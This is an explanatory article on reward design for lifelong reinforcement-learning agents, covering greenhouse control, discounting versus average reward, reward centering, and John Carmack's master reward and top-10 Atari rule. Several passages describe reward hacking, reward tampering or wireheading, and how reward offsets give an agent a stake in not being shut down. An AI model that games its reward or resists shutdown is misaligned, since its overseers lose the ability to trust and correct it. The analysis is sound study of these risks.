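# Reward design for long-running agents: rewards set by a designer and rewards an agent makes for itself

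## Reward, return and agents that never stop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score for what follows. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent takes in an observation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a single number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and learning changes the policy to increase the rewards the agent receives over time. Many of the field's famous results come from games, which end. An agent meant to run for years needs a reward that still gives it a reason to act after any single job is over, and it is an open question whether a designer has to supply that reward or the agent could make its own.

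Suppose a grower puts such an agent in charge of a tomato greenhouse and plans to leave it there for years. Engineers already study this kind of control, mostly in simulation. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) presents an open-source simulator in which an agent observes the indoor climate, the crop and the weather, and works six controls: the boiler, the carbon dioxide supply, the roof vents, the lamps, a screen that keeps heat in and a screen that keeps lamplight in. A policy can be written by hand or learned. The simulator includes a hand-written one that runs the lamps from midnight to 6 p.m. unless the sun is strong, and heats whenever the air falls below 19.5°C in the light period or 16.5°C in the dark. A learned policy replaces those rules with a neural network.

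The reward at each step is the value of the fruit grown since the last step, minus the cost of heat, carbon dioxide and light. It also includes a penalty when the temperature is outside 15–34°C, carbon dioxide is outside 300–1,600 parts per million, or relative humidity is outside 50–85 per cent. Suppose that in one mild hour the plants grow €5 worth of fruit and the equipment uses €3 worth of energy, so the reward is 2. In the next hour a cold front arrives, growth falls to €4 and energy use rises to €6, so the reward is −2. The heating kept the plants alive, so whether the extra energy use was a mistake depends on how much fruit they yield over the following weeks. The agent therefore learns to maximise the return, which combines the rewards from many steps into one quantity.

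The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one such number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. An ordinary-sounding goal such as "earn as much as possible while keeping average gas use under a ceiling" can violate them, because a penalty per unit of gas cannot always reproduce a hard limit on an average. The greenhouse penalties work around a similar difficulty. The learning algorithms cannot handle a constraint separately, so the designers built it into the reward.

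### When there is no last harvest

An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, after which the agent starts afresh. A growing season is a natural episode because the grower plants at the start and clears the greenhouse at the end. The better policy is the one with the larger sum of rewards over the season. Van Laatum and colleagues trained and tested their controllers on sixty days of spring weather from Schiphol airport, so their score leaves out any effects on the crop that would appear after the sixtieth day. A continuing task has no end and no reset, and an agent left in charge of a greenhouse for years faces something close to it.

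Total reward may not distinguish between policies when an agent runs forever. If one policy makes a profit of €100 a day and another €90, a season of 300 days gives €30,000 against €27,000. If both run forever, both totals grow without limit, so comparing them no longer shows that the first policy is better. One remedy is to multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Another is to compare the average reward per step. These choices affect how the agent runs the greenhouse. With a γ of 0.99 per day, a euro that arrives a year from now counts for about two and a half cents today, so an agent that learns under that discount has almost no reason to protect the soil for crops three years away.

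Ending an episode can also hide the consequences of an agent's actions. In the last hours of a season scored on its own, heating only lowers the return, because the fruit it would grow isn't counted. And if every simulated season begins with clean glass and healthy soil, an agent can ruin both each autumn without ever facing the result. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note that a reset can refill resources, undo changes to the environment, and rescue the agent from a bad state. They argue that claims about lifelong learners need evidence from one uninterrupted lifetime, in which learning continues throughout and no outside signal marks where one task stops and the next starts. This is stricter than requiring only a continuing task, and they know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten of the properties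 they consider desirable under such conditions.

Learning also gets harder. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran four standard algorithms on five simulated robots that never returned to a starting position. On three of the robots, no algorithm learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. The researchers then added rare random resets, which occurred at each step with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. On the swimming robot, the best of these settings raised the final reward rates of three algorithms, measured above the rate for random behaviour, by 370, 465 and 1,384 per cent. On a robot that pushes objects, resets made almost no difference.

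The researchers plotted where the robots had been and found two causes. A humanoid that should have stood up stayed in one low posture for long periods because its own exploration was too weak to get it out. A reset would have freed it. One of the swimmer's joint angles could grow without limit and drifted to about −50 radians, so the algorithm kept receiving readings unlike any it had learned from. When the researchers wrapped the angle to a single turn, the same three algorithms improved greatly without resets. The percentages come from small simulated bodies and algorithms from 2015 to 2018, so we shouldn't expect the same figures in a greenhouse. The causes are more likely to apply there. An agent could keep a mediocre climate regime for months because it has never tried another, and a reading such as "days since installation" would reach a value new to the agent every day.

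A restart can also remain available but carry a penalty. In another set of tests, Wan and colleagues deducted 10 points each time a walking robot fell, put it back on its feet, and went on counting its rewards. Policies trained this way did better on the continuing test than policies trained on the episodic version, because they accepted more falls in exchange for more reward between them. In the greenhouse, the equivalent is pulling out the tomato plants and starting again. This ends the scoring in a seasonal task, but in a continuing task it is a decision that leaves the agent without fruit for several weeks.

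### Writing the reward, measuring it and picking subgoals

Discussions of where an agent's reward comes from tend to conflate three jobs that different people or systems can do: writing the top-level reward, measuring it at every step, and choosing subgoals. The top-level reward determines whether the agent's other goals count as good or bad. Subgoals are worth reaching only because they help to earn that reward.

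In the greenhouse studies, people write the reward, and two teams that both aim to reward profit can count different costs. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) subtracts the cost of water and crop maintenance. The GreenLight-Gym reward includes neither. It also omits the electricity for vents and screens as negligible, so the agent isn't charged for moving them. Its designers rescaled profit and penalties to run from 0 to 1, using penalty limits they chose by hand, and this rescaling sets the rate at which the agent can trade profit against humidity.

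The person who sets a goal and the agent that learns to meet it can also have different observations. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the goal belongs to the agent, which can work out the reward from its own observations. In the second, the goal belongs to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and passes the agent a number as its reward. An example of the second case is a grower who reads the bank statement while the agent reads the thermometers.

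A reward may have to rely on stand-ins for quantities that a simulator does not model or instruments do not measure. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that its crop model does not link disease to yield, so penalties on the indoor climate stand in for the harm from disease. In *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) split a greenhouse reward into seven named parts, including temperature, humidity, light and screen use, and recorded each one. Where logs from real greenhouses lacked a direct measurement of heating or carbon dioxide flow, they inferred it from the settings, so some parts of the reward rest on estimates.

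Their results also show that two agents can earn nearly the same return while running a greenhouse differently. In the simulator, a tomato controller trained with the itemised reward scored 169.5, and one trained with the ordinary single-number reward scored 168.8. Yet simple decision rules accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in thermal-screen behaviour under the itemised reward, compared with 65 per cent under the single number. These results do not show which controller would produce more tomatoes in a real greenhouse, and Bie and colleagues do not claim that they do.

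*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, the number that would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives. Two kinds of failure can occur when these differ.

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, the greenhouse agent could keep the air so humid that real tomatoes would rot and still earn high reward, because the yield model used to calculate its reward doesn't account for rot.

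Reward tampering, also called wireheading, is interfering with the process that produces the reward. The greenhouse agent would be tampering if it rewrote the program that computes profit or fed that program false weights from the fruit scale.

Setting subgoals is the job that designers most readily leave to the agent. The designer doesn't have to reward drying the air before nightfall if damp nights lead to less fruit and the agent can learn the connection. Rewarding subgoals directly can also backfire, since an agent rewarded for tall plants may grow tall plants and few tomatoes. An agent can therefore set itself thousands of goals over the years, including some its designer never thought of, while the designer's reward, which ranks those goals, does not change.

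### Four arrangements

The table applies four ways of supplying a top-level reward to the same greenhouse.

| Arrangement | In the greenhouse | Who or what writes the top-level reward | What the designer still fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The designer writes a task reward | Each hour pays the value of new fruit minus the cost of heat, carbon dioxide and light | The designer | The reward itself |
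| 2. The designer writes an intrinsic reward | Each hour pays the size of the error in the agent's forecast of the indoor climate | The designer, as a formula over the agent's own experience | The formula |
| 3. A search finds the reward | A program tries out reward functions in simulated greenhouses and keeps the one whose agents make the most profit over their lifetimes | The search program | The outer criterion, lifetime profit |
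| 4. The agent may rewrite its top-level reward | The agent starts with profit and may later replace it with leaf area, rare varieties or anything else | The agent, after the start | Only the starting reward |

Arrangement 2 rewards something like curiosity instead of success at a task. An agent rewarded for forecasting errors has a reason to try unfamiliar combinations of vents and lamps. It may open the roof on a frosty night because it has no data on frost, so the crop can die while the reward stays high. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that general-purpose formulas of this kind often fit the task badly. The curious agents they used for comparison also received a task reward, which mixes arrangements 1 and 2.

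Their own method belongs to arrangement 3. A new agent starts with a random policy and learns only from a candidate reward over a lifetime of many episodes. An outer procedure then adds up the task reward the agent collected over that lifetime and adjusts the candidate to raise the total. In the greenhouse, the search might find a reward that favors experiments in the first months and steady habits later, without anyone specifying either. The search would still select candidates by profit. Biological evolution has the same structure, but it has no designer and selects by reproduction instead of profit.

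People say that "the system invents its own reward" in arrangements 2, 3 and 4, but the designer's role differs in each. In arrangement 2, a person chooses the formula that turns the agent's experience into reward. In arrangement 3, a person chooses a test, and a search finds a formula that passes it. The search needs this criterion before it can begin, but nobody has to write out the reward that the agent will learn from. Only arrangement 4 leaves the designer's criterion behind, which raises the question of how an agent could judge one new top-level reward better than another.

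### Reward, goal and instruction

In training, the reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a policy. It may play no part afterwards. Meinert and colleagues observe that developers commonly train a system in one phase and then deploy it with fixed parameters. A greenhouse controller deployed this way keeps opening vents without receiving any reward.

The goal of a trained system is whatever its behaviour steers towards, including in situations that training never covered, and it can differ from the reward. Suppose that high carbon dioxide went together with fast growth in every simulated season. A policy that steers towards fruit and a policy that steers towards high carbon dioxide would then earn the same rewards, so training would not favour either. In a real greenhouse with a leaking roof, the second may pump gas through the gap all day. Safety researchers use the term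 outer alignment for whether the training process aims at what the designer intended, and inner alignment for whether the learned system has taken on that aim. Everitt and colleagues deal only with outer alignment, so a reward process that no agent can tamper with would not determine what goal a trained system acquires.

An instruction in a prompt is an input to the model, not a reward. If the grower puts a language model in charge and types "keep the crop healthy and spend less than €50 a day on gas", the model receives that sentence alongside the sensor readings. Typing it does not change the model's parameters. In the lifelong setting that Meinert and colleagues describe, such a message can be part of ordinary interaction, as another observation that includes someone's request. If the model complies, it does so because earlier training, which may have included rewards for following instructions,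 shaped how it responds to such text. The effects of that training remain even when the prompt is empty.

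## John Carmack on the reward for a lifelong learner

John Carmack is a programmer who co-founded the games company id Software and led the programming of Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake. He later built rockets at Armadillo Aerospace and laid the technical groundwork for the Oculus virtual-reality headsets. In 2022 he founded Keen Technologies to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as software that could do any job a person does through a computer. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) reports that Keen raised $20 million in its first funding round and later formed a partnership with Richard Sutton that aims to produce a genuine AI prototype by 2030. Carmack wants an agent that learns throughout one unbroken life, where a seasonal reward like the greenhouse's stops working. He said in 2022 that such an agent needs a top-level reward, and in 2025 he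 sketched one.

### The 2022 interview

In *John Carmack*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack guessed that fewer than six key insights were still missing for AGI, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He didn't claim to know what they were, but he described a gap that concerns reward. His example was Gato, a single DeepMind model that plays many Atari games and does other tasks too. Gato learned the games from other programs that had mastered them by reinforcement learning, each using a reward function that someone coded by hand for that game. Carmack said that none of them spends a summer afternoon playing Atari because that's the most interesting thing it could be doing.

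He contrasted these systems with a living being, which learns continuously and isn't built for any one task. Where people can write down a reward or a measure of error, he expected a specialised system to be cheaper to train and run. That leaves work such as contributing to a strategy meeting, which he considered too vague for a precise formula. An agent doing that work would still need some internal reward for being valuable to people.

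Fridman asked whether an intelligent system needs something like a fear of death. Carmack doubted it. He said mortality provides reward signals to people, but with machines "we will be in control of the reward signals". He thought something fundamental would still have to produce curiosity and goal setting, and he expected it to work through positive reward, negative reward or both. He called it the "master reward", above all the local, task-specific rewards, but had no strong opinion about what it should be.

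It's unclear whether Carmack counted the master reward among the half-dozen missing insights. In two transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he says "I doubt that might be one of those half dozen key things", and then describes the master reward as something that has to be sorted out. He may have meant that he doubted it was one of the insights, or he may have started to say that he had no doubt it was. The end of the sentence fits the second meaning a little better, but it's too tangled to support either reading.

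Carmack said explicitly that some top-level criterion must exist, but not that people should write it out as a formula. Elsewhere in the interview, he imagined a specialist in child development who would tell a young system "good boy" or "bad boy" as it explored. This trainer would control the reward without anyone having defined good behaviour in advance.

Carmack gave no argument that people would keep this control, which they would lose if the agent tampered with its reward. He thought safety questions in general could wait until a system learned in a recognisably human way, even if only at the level of a toddler with a learning disability.

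The interview is good evidence of what an experienced engineer thought was missing, and the point about hand-coded Atari rewards is easy to check against the published systems. But the need for a master reward is a conjecture. Carmack named no system that had failed for lack of one, and he didn't consider giving an agent many separate task rewards and having a person decide which one applies.

### George Hotz and the human reward function

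George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, raised a similar question on his blog, geohot, in September 2022. He wrote that the phrase "What is the human reward function?" had long been on his whiteboard. He believed its basis is in human DNA, and he saw no way to learn it except through "millennia of multi agent survival competition". For a robot, he would start with simple hand-coded rewards, such as one for standing or one for moving. He imagined adding curiosity and self-preservation later, and thought this might not be too hard.

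Hotz could hold both views because he separated the things people find rewarding from whatever makes them rewarding. A line of white powder excites an addict, yet no gene specifies white powder, so the addict must have learned that response. People learn to value money in a similar way. He thought evolution supplied a "meta reward function" that underlies these learned rewards. He guessed that it combines parts including predicting what comes next, curiosity, copying other people and perhaps doing what they want, and that the weights differ from person to person.

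Carmack also used the term "meta reward", but for a reward that ranks the rewards of particular tasks, while Hotz meant the source of the new rewards a person acquires over a lifetime. Carmack treated the master reward as something for engineers to work out. Hotz doubted that anyone could specify a complete reward even for driving, "never mind for life", and concluded that reinforcement learning would eventually have to take place among other real agents.

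Hotz's appeal to evolution explains where the human reward came from, but it doesn't show that a useful machine needs the same one. The case for a humanlike reward is stronger under his definition of AGI, a machine that can take almost any human job, because such a machine has to work alongside people and learn from them. An agent that only has to keep finding new games to master might need only a much simpler reward.

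### A room full of Atari games

Carmack described a reward of that simpler kind in 2025, in a talk at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. Amii's page for the talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), mostly describes a robot that plays a real Atari console. His written notes, Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), also contain a short passage headed "Meta-curiosity", in which he considers how a person would behave in a room with nothing but Atari games. He expected the person to play one game for a while, get bored and switch to another, and to abandon some games out of frustration.

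He then proposed a reward that might make an agent behave this way. When the agent gets a new top-10 score on a game, it earns reward in proportion to how much that score improves its average. Scores are human-normalised, which usually means that random play counts as 0 and a reference human player as 1, so that games with different point scales can be compared. Carmack added that the reward needs "some tail-off" for games at which the agent becomes massively superhuman. He also wanted to keep the best average on record, so that an agent would gain nothing by playing badly for a while and then playing well.

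In the rest of the passage, Carmack asks whether the agent must be forced to try other games, whether it needs a minimum playing time, whether it should switch only when a game ends, and whether it can "rage quit". The slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, include the heading and the question about a library of arcade games, but not the top-10 rule. The rule is therefore a few lines of working notes, with no equation or supporting experiment.

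Atari agents usually receive reward every time the score changes. Carmack looked for an alternative partly because he observed that people don't watch the score much while they play. In Yar's Revenge they can see it only between levels. Points can also mislead. His examples were Breakout and Space Invaders, which award more points for higher targets. He argued that most valuable work is a long sequence of actions with a reward only at the end. The top-10 rule resembles that work, because the agent can't know whether it has earned anything until it has a final score.

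### What the top-10 rule would pay

Carmack's notes don't work through an example. The calculations and consequences that follow are an analysis of his rule, not claims he has made.

Suppose an agent's ten best scores on a game are all 0.2, and it then scores 0.5. The new score replaces one of the old ones, the average rises to 0.23, and the agent earns 0.03. A score of 1.0 would have earned it 0.08. Ten games at 1.0 would replace the whole list and earn 0.8 in total.

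The table compares Carmack's rule with one that rewards any rise in the average score of the last ten games. The agent starts with ten scores of 0.2 under both rules.

| What the agent does next | Reward if only the last ten games count | Reward if the ten best scores stay on record |
|---|---|---|
| Plays ten games at 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deliberately plays ten games at 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays ten games at 1.0 again | 0.8 | 0 |
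| Total | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If only recent games count, the agent can repeat the cycle forever and collect 0.8 every twenty games without improving. An agent that plays steadily at 1.0 gets no further reward, so the cheating agent ends up with more. The designer could also stop the cycle by deducting reward whenever the recent average falls, but then an agent that tried a new strategy would lose reward while still learning it. Keeping the best average avoids this penalty, since the agent loses only time when it plays a bad game.

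If the reward is based on the best average on record, each reward equals the new best average minus the old one. The intermediate averages cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is the final average minus the first. Improving from 0.2 to 1.0 therefore gives a total reward of 0.8, whether it takes the agent ten games or ten thousand. A discount factor would give early improvement more weight, but it wouldn't create any further rewards.

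The rule could produce boredom without a separate mechanism for it. As the agent approaches the best play it can manage in one game, the rewards from that game shrink, and a game it has barely tried offers more. A game at which it makes no progress gives no reward, so the agent has a reason to leave that one too.

At first, an agent can't tell a hopeless game from a slow one. Montezuma's Revenge requires long exploration before a player scores any points, and an agent following the top-10 rule might abandon it before reaching them. Researchers have made some progress on such games with curiosity rewards, but Carmack judged that agents were still orders of magnitude less efficient at them than people. An agent also has no experience from which to estimate the reward in a game it has never played, which may be why he asked about forcing it to try other games.

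The tail-off addresses the opposite problem, a game that the agent never has reason to leave. If scores can keep rising far beyond human level, one game could keep providing reward for years. Carmack didn't specify a formula, but suppose the credited score levels off at 2, twice the human reference. An agent that started each of fifty games with an average of 0 could then receive at most 100 in total reward from them. After that, nothing it did in those games would bring any more.

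So each game's reward runs out, and the agent can earn more only from new games. Someone has to supply those games, with a scoring system and a human reference score for each. In the greenhouse, a new crop could be a new game, but the grower would have to decide how to score it. If the agent could add games itself, it could invent an endless series of trivial ones and collect the reward for mastering each. Under the top-10 rule, the agent can choose its subgoals, but someone else has to decide what counts as a game.

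An agent can also earn rewards by luck. If it has stopped improving and its scores vary at random around the same level, its hundredth game has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the top ten, and its thousandth has a 1 in 100 chance. Over the first thousand games, it would still replace an entry about 46 times after filling the list. These rewards become rarer, but the agent can keep earning them by playing more games without getting any better.

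The rule gives no direct reward for remembering a game, either. Once an average of 1.0 is on record, the agent loses no reward if it forgets how to play, and it earns none for relearning the game until it beats one of its ten recorded scores. This matters because the Keen Technologies notes describe forgetting as a serious unsolved problem. When an agent returns to an old game after learning others, it plays almost at random at first.

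Carmack's plan for a new benchmark does test memory. An agent would cycle through a set of games, and only its scores in the last cycle would count. The Keen Technologies slides suggest eight games and three cycles, with 400,000 frames per cycle. An agent could have ten excellent scores for every game and still fail this test. If the benchmark is the outer criterion, the top-10 rule rewards only part of what an agent needs to meet it.

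### Reading the score

Carmack's remarks about measuring the reward deserve more weight than the top-10 rule because they come from his team's experience. For the 2025 demonstration, software had to read the score from a camera image of the television screen. This turned out to be the trickiest part of the project. The team wrote several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction in public. It dropped some games because the score wasn't always visible. Berzerk, for example, moves its score around and shows other things in its place.

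The team also built its own console, which displays the score as AprilTags, square black-and-white markers that a camera can identify reliably. In a simulator, the program can pass the score to the agent as a number. Once the agent had to learn from a camera, the team needed extra equipment to deliver that number.

The top-10 rule would make reading errors more harmful. If the ten best scores are all 1.0 and the software misreads the next score of 1.0 as 10.0, the average rises to 1.9 and the agent gets a reward of 0.9, unless the tail-off reduces it. That is more than it got for improving from 0.2 to human level. The false score also stays on the list permanently, whereas a list of recent games would drop it after ten more games. If certain screens regularly caused such errors, the agent would have a reason to seek out those screens, which would be reward hacking.

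### Keen's work in 2026

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which Sutton and Carmack co-authored, describes a later version of the robot. Three motors move an ordinary joystick, and a camera records both the game and the tags that carry the reward. The robot learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo in separate runs of five and a half hours, and improved at all six. The researchers repeated each game four or five times, about 145 hours in total, and never had to intervene.

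The reward in these experiments is simpler than the game score because the tags can show only 1, 0 or −1. A dot in Ms. Pac-Man therefore earns the agent as much as a bonus item worth many more points. The researchers chose the game for each run, and they report no tests of the top-10 rule or of an agent that picks its own games. The results support Carmack's claim that a robot can learn Atari in real time from a camera, but they give no evidence about boredom or a master reward.

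Another of its experiments shows why a lifelong learner might need reward after its initial training. Javed and colleagues took policies that had learned for six hours on one robot and ran them on another of the same design. Performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the researchers tested letting the agent keep learning on the new robot, it improved. An agent can adapt this way only if something still measures its reward after the move.

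The learning algorithm's settings also suggest that this agent is far from being able to use the top-10 rule. It runs at 30 frames per second with a discount factor of 0.99 per frame. A reward ten seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its value, and a reward one minute away for less than a ten-millionth. If the only reward came at the end of a game lasting several minutes, it would have almost no influence on the opening moves. Choosing which game to play would need a much longer horizon, perhaps with a separate part of the agent making that choice once per game.

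Some of the people who built the robot have since left Keen. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, left in July to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. Carmack had listed both among six researchers in his 2025 slides. Carmack was still working on AI every day in February, according to PC Gamer's *John Carmack reflects on the hardware that made Wolfenstein 3D* (2026).

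## The mathematics of reward without an end

Keen's Atari robot learned with a discount factor that made a reward one minute away almost worthless. That is tolerable in Pong, but an agent that runs for years needs a rule for weighing rewards that are much further apart. The choice of rule can change which behaviour counts as best, and it affects how much the agent loses if someone switches it off.

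### Sums, discounts and averages

As the greenhouse profits showed, a plain sum can't rank policies that run forever, because any steady positive reward adds up to infinity.

The discounted return keeps the total finite. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, it is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The same fraction is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

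The average reward is the sum of the first n rewards divided by n, as n grows without limit. It gives every step the same weight, however distant.

Suppose the agent has to settle into one of two loops. Loop A gives a reward of 1 at every step, while loop B gives a reward of 20 at every tenth step and 0 at the others. The first reward of 20 in loop B has a weight of γ⁹, and the pattern repeats every ten steps, so the loop's discounted return from the start is 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰).

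| Way of combining the rewards | Loop A | Loop B | Better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | B |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.8 | 5 | about 3 | A |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 10 | about 11.9 | B |

An agent prefers loop B only when γ is above about 0.87. If loop B instead gave a reward of 2,000 at every thousandth step, its average reward per step would still be 2, but the agent would need a γ above roughly 0.9987 to choose it. So a discount factor that is high enough for one environment can be too low for another where good plans take longer to produce reward.

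Average reward also has a weakness, because no finite stretch of rewards affects an infinite average. An agent that earns nothing for ten years and then 2 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 2 per step from the first day. Bowling and colleagues use a finer comparison, in which one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its expected running total is always at least as high. This comparison ranks the second agent higher, because the first never makes up for the ten years without reward. It also ranks loop B above loop A without a discount, since B's total overtakes A's at the tenth step and never falls behind again.

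### The case against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting has a more basic problem than the choice of γ. An optimization problem needs a single number for each candidate solution. Under the usual definition for continuing tasks, however, a policy is optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy exists, but an agent can only be sure of representing it if it can store a separate choice for every state. Most interesting environments have too many states for that, so the agent has to use an approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies and usually not the optimal one. Among the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from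 others, and the definition doesn't determine which is best.

To illustrate this with the two loops, suppose an agent is too simple to track its position in loop B and must commit to one loop for good. With γ at 0.8, loop A has a value of 5 and loop B has a value of 3 when the agent is at the start of loop B. When the next step in loop B is the one that gives a reward of 20, loop A still has a value of 5 but loop B has a value of 22.4, so neither commitment is better from every position.

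A designer could break the tie by scoring each policy from the state in which the agent began. Naik and colleagues object that this gives lasting importance to a state the agent may never revisit. A fairer score would average the discounted returns over all the states a policy visits, weighted by the time it spends in each. At a γ of 0.8, loop B scores 10, averaged over its ten positions, and loop A scores 5. Loop B scores twice as much as loop A at any discount factor, because this score always equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. The discount factor therefore doesn't affect the ranking, so the designer might as well maximise average reward directly.

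Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted return of each available action and favour the highest estimate in the current state. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, where its choice depends on the discount factor γ. In theory, raising γ past some critical value ensures that the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences in that environment, which the designer doesn't know beforehand, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

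Discounting can even stop an agent from going to a goal it can reach, as *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows with a row of six positions. The agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and staying forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip costs about 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the agent never leaves.

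These arguments are strongest when the designer wants good performance over the long run and uses discounting only to keep the sums finite. A grower who needs cash this year may value early money more than later money. In that case the discount is part of the goal, although a neural network still isn't guaranteed to find one policy that is best from every state.

### Subtracting the average

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses discounting inside the algorithm but treats average reward as the goal. The method estimates the average reward and subtracts this estimate from each reward before learning.

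Centering the rewards helps because a discounted return consists mostly of a large number that doesn't affect the agent's choices. For a policy with average reward r, the value of any state is r/(1 − γ), plus a part that depends on the state, plus an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1. Only the differences between states matter when the agent picks an action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent circles through three states and earns 3 on one of the moves, so its average reward is 1 per move. At a γ of 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are worth 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An algorithm that estimates the uncentered values with an error of 2 per cent may get their order wrong.

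The researchers tested this on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepts, depending on the job's priority. With ordinary Q-learning, the learned values grew from about 5 to 1,434 as the discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.999, and performance deteriorated at high discount factors. With centering, the values stayed near or below 0.5 and performance didn't deteriorate. Results were similar on two tasks without resets, pushing a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum.

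Estimating the average reward is harder when the agent explores with one policy while learning about another. In a row of seven states, the policy it was learning about had an average reward of 0.25, but an exploring policy that drifted towards the better end produced an estimate of about 0.5. Updating the estimate from the algorithm's prediction errors instead of the raw rewards brought it much closer to 0.25.

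Wan and colleagues later applied this version to the four algorithms they had run on simulated robots. The average improvement in reward rate ranged from 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm. The method removed much, but not all, of the irrelevant constant. Naik and colleagues propose that centering might also let an agent change its discount factor during its life, looking only a short way ahead while the world is unfamiliar and further ahead once it becomes predictable. They haven't built such an agent.

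### Rewards that stop, recur or run dry

No method of combining rewards can guide an agent that has no more rewards to earn. Suppose the greenhouse agent gets 100 when it harvests its first tonne of tomatoes, and nothing after that. Before the harvest, an agent that discounts future rewards has a reason to hurry. Afterwards every action leads to a return of 0, so tending the plants earns the same return as letting them die. The agent may go on tending them because its policy already does so, but if the policy drifts, no reward will correct it. An agent that maximises average reward has no reason even to collect the 100, because 100 spread over an endless run averages 0.

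A recurring reward, such as 1 for every hour in which the crop is healthy, doesn't have this problem under either rule. The agent can still gain from acting well in its tenth year, and if disease strikes, it has a reason to restore the crop. But once the agent has found a routine that keeps the plants healthy, it gets no extra reward for a better one.

Rewards for improvement or discovery often dwindle. If a reward starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, the total over an endless run is 100 and the long-run average per step is 0. Carmack's top-10 rule has a similar limit if credited scores level off and nobody supplies new games. Such a reward can drive learning early on, but on its own it leaves the agent in nearly the same position as the one-off reward does.

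### Adding a constant to every step

Designers sometimes add a constant, positive or negative, to every reward, for instance to make all the rewards positive. In a task that can't end, adding c at every step raises every policy's average reward by c and every discounted return by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. With 3 added to each step, the two loops average 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, and at a γ of 0.9 their returns become 40 and 41.9.

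Adding a constant to every reward can still hurt learning. When Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task, the best policy stayed the same, but ordinary Q-learning behaved quite differently in each version. Centering the rewards removed these differences.

If the agent can affect when an episode ends, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A ten-step route scores −10 and a twenty-step route scores −20, so the agent should take the shorter one. Adding 1 to every step's reward makes both routes score 0. Adding 2 makes them score 10 and 20, and the agent does best by wandering without ever reaching the goal.

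A physical agent resembles the second case in that someone can always cut the power. Suppose the designer represents being off as a state with a reward of 0 at every step. With γ at 0.999, an agent that receives −1 at every working step has a return of −1,000, so it would get a higher return by being off. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each working step, the agent's return is 1,000 and staying on is better. Adding 2 to the reward for each step in the off state as well would restore the original preference for being off. The preference depends on the gap between the reward for running and the reward assigned to being off.

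### What an agent loses at shutdown

If the agent receives a reward of 0 while it is off, its loss from a shutdown is the discounted value of the rewards it would otherwise have received. The table uses a γ of 0.999.

| Reward | Loss if someone switches the agent off now |
|---|---|
| 1 at every step, forever | 1,000 |
| A single payment of 100, due on the tenth step | about 99 |
| The same payment, already collected | 0 |
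| 1 at first, shrinking by 1 per cent a step | about 91 |
| The shrinking reward, 1,000 steps later | about 0.004 |

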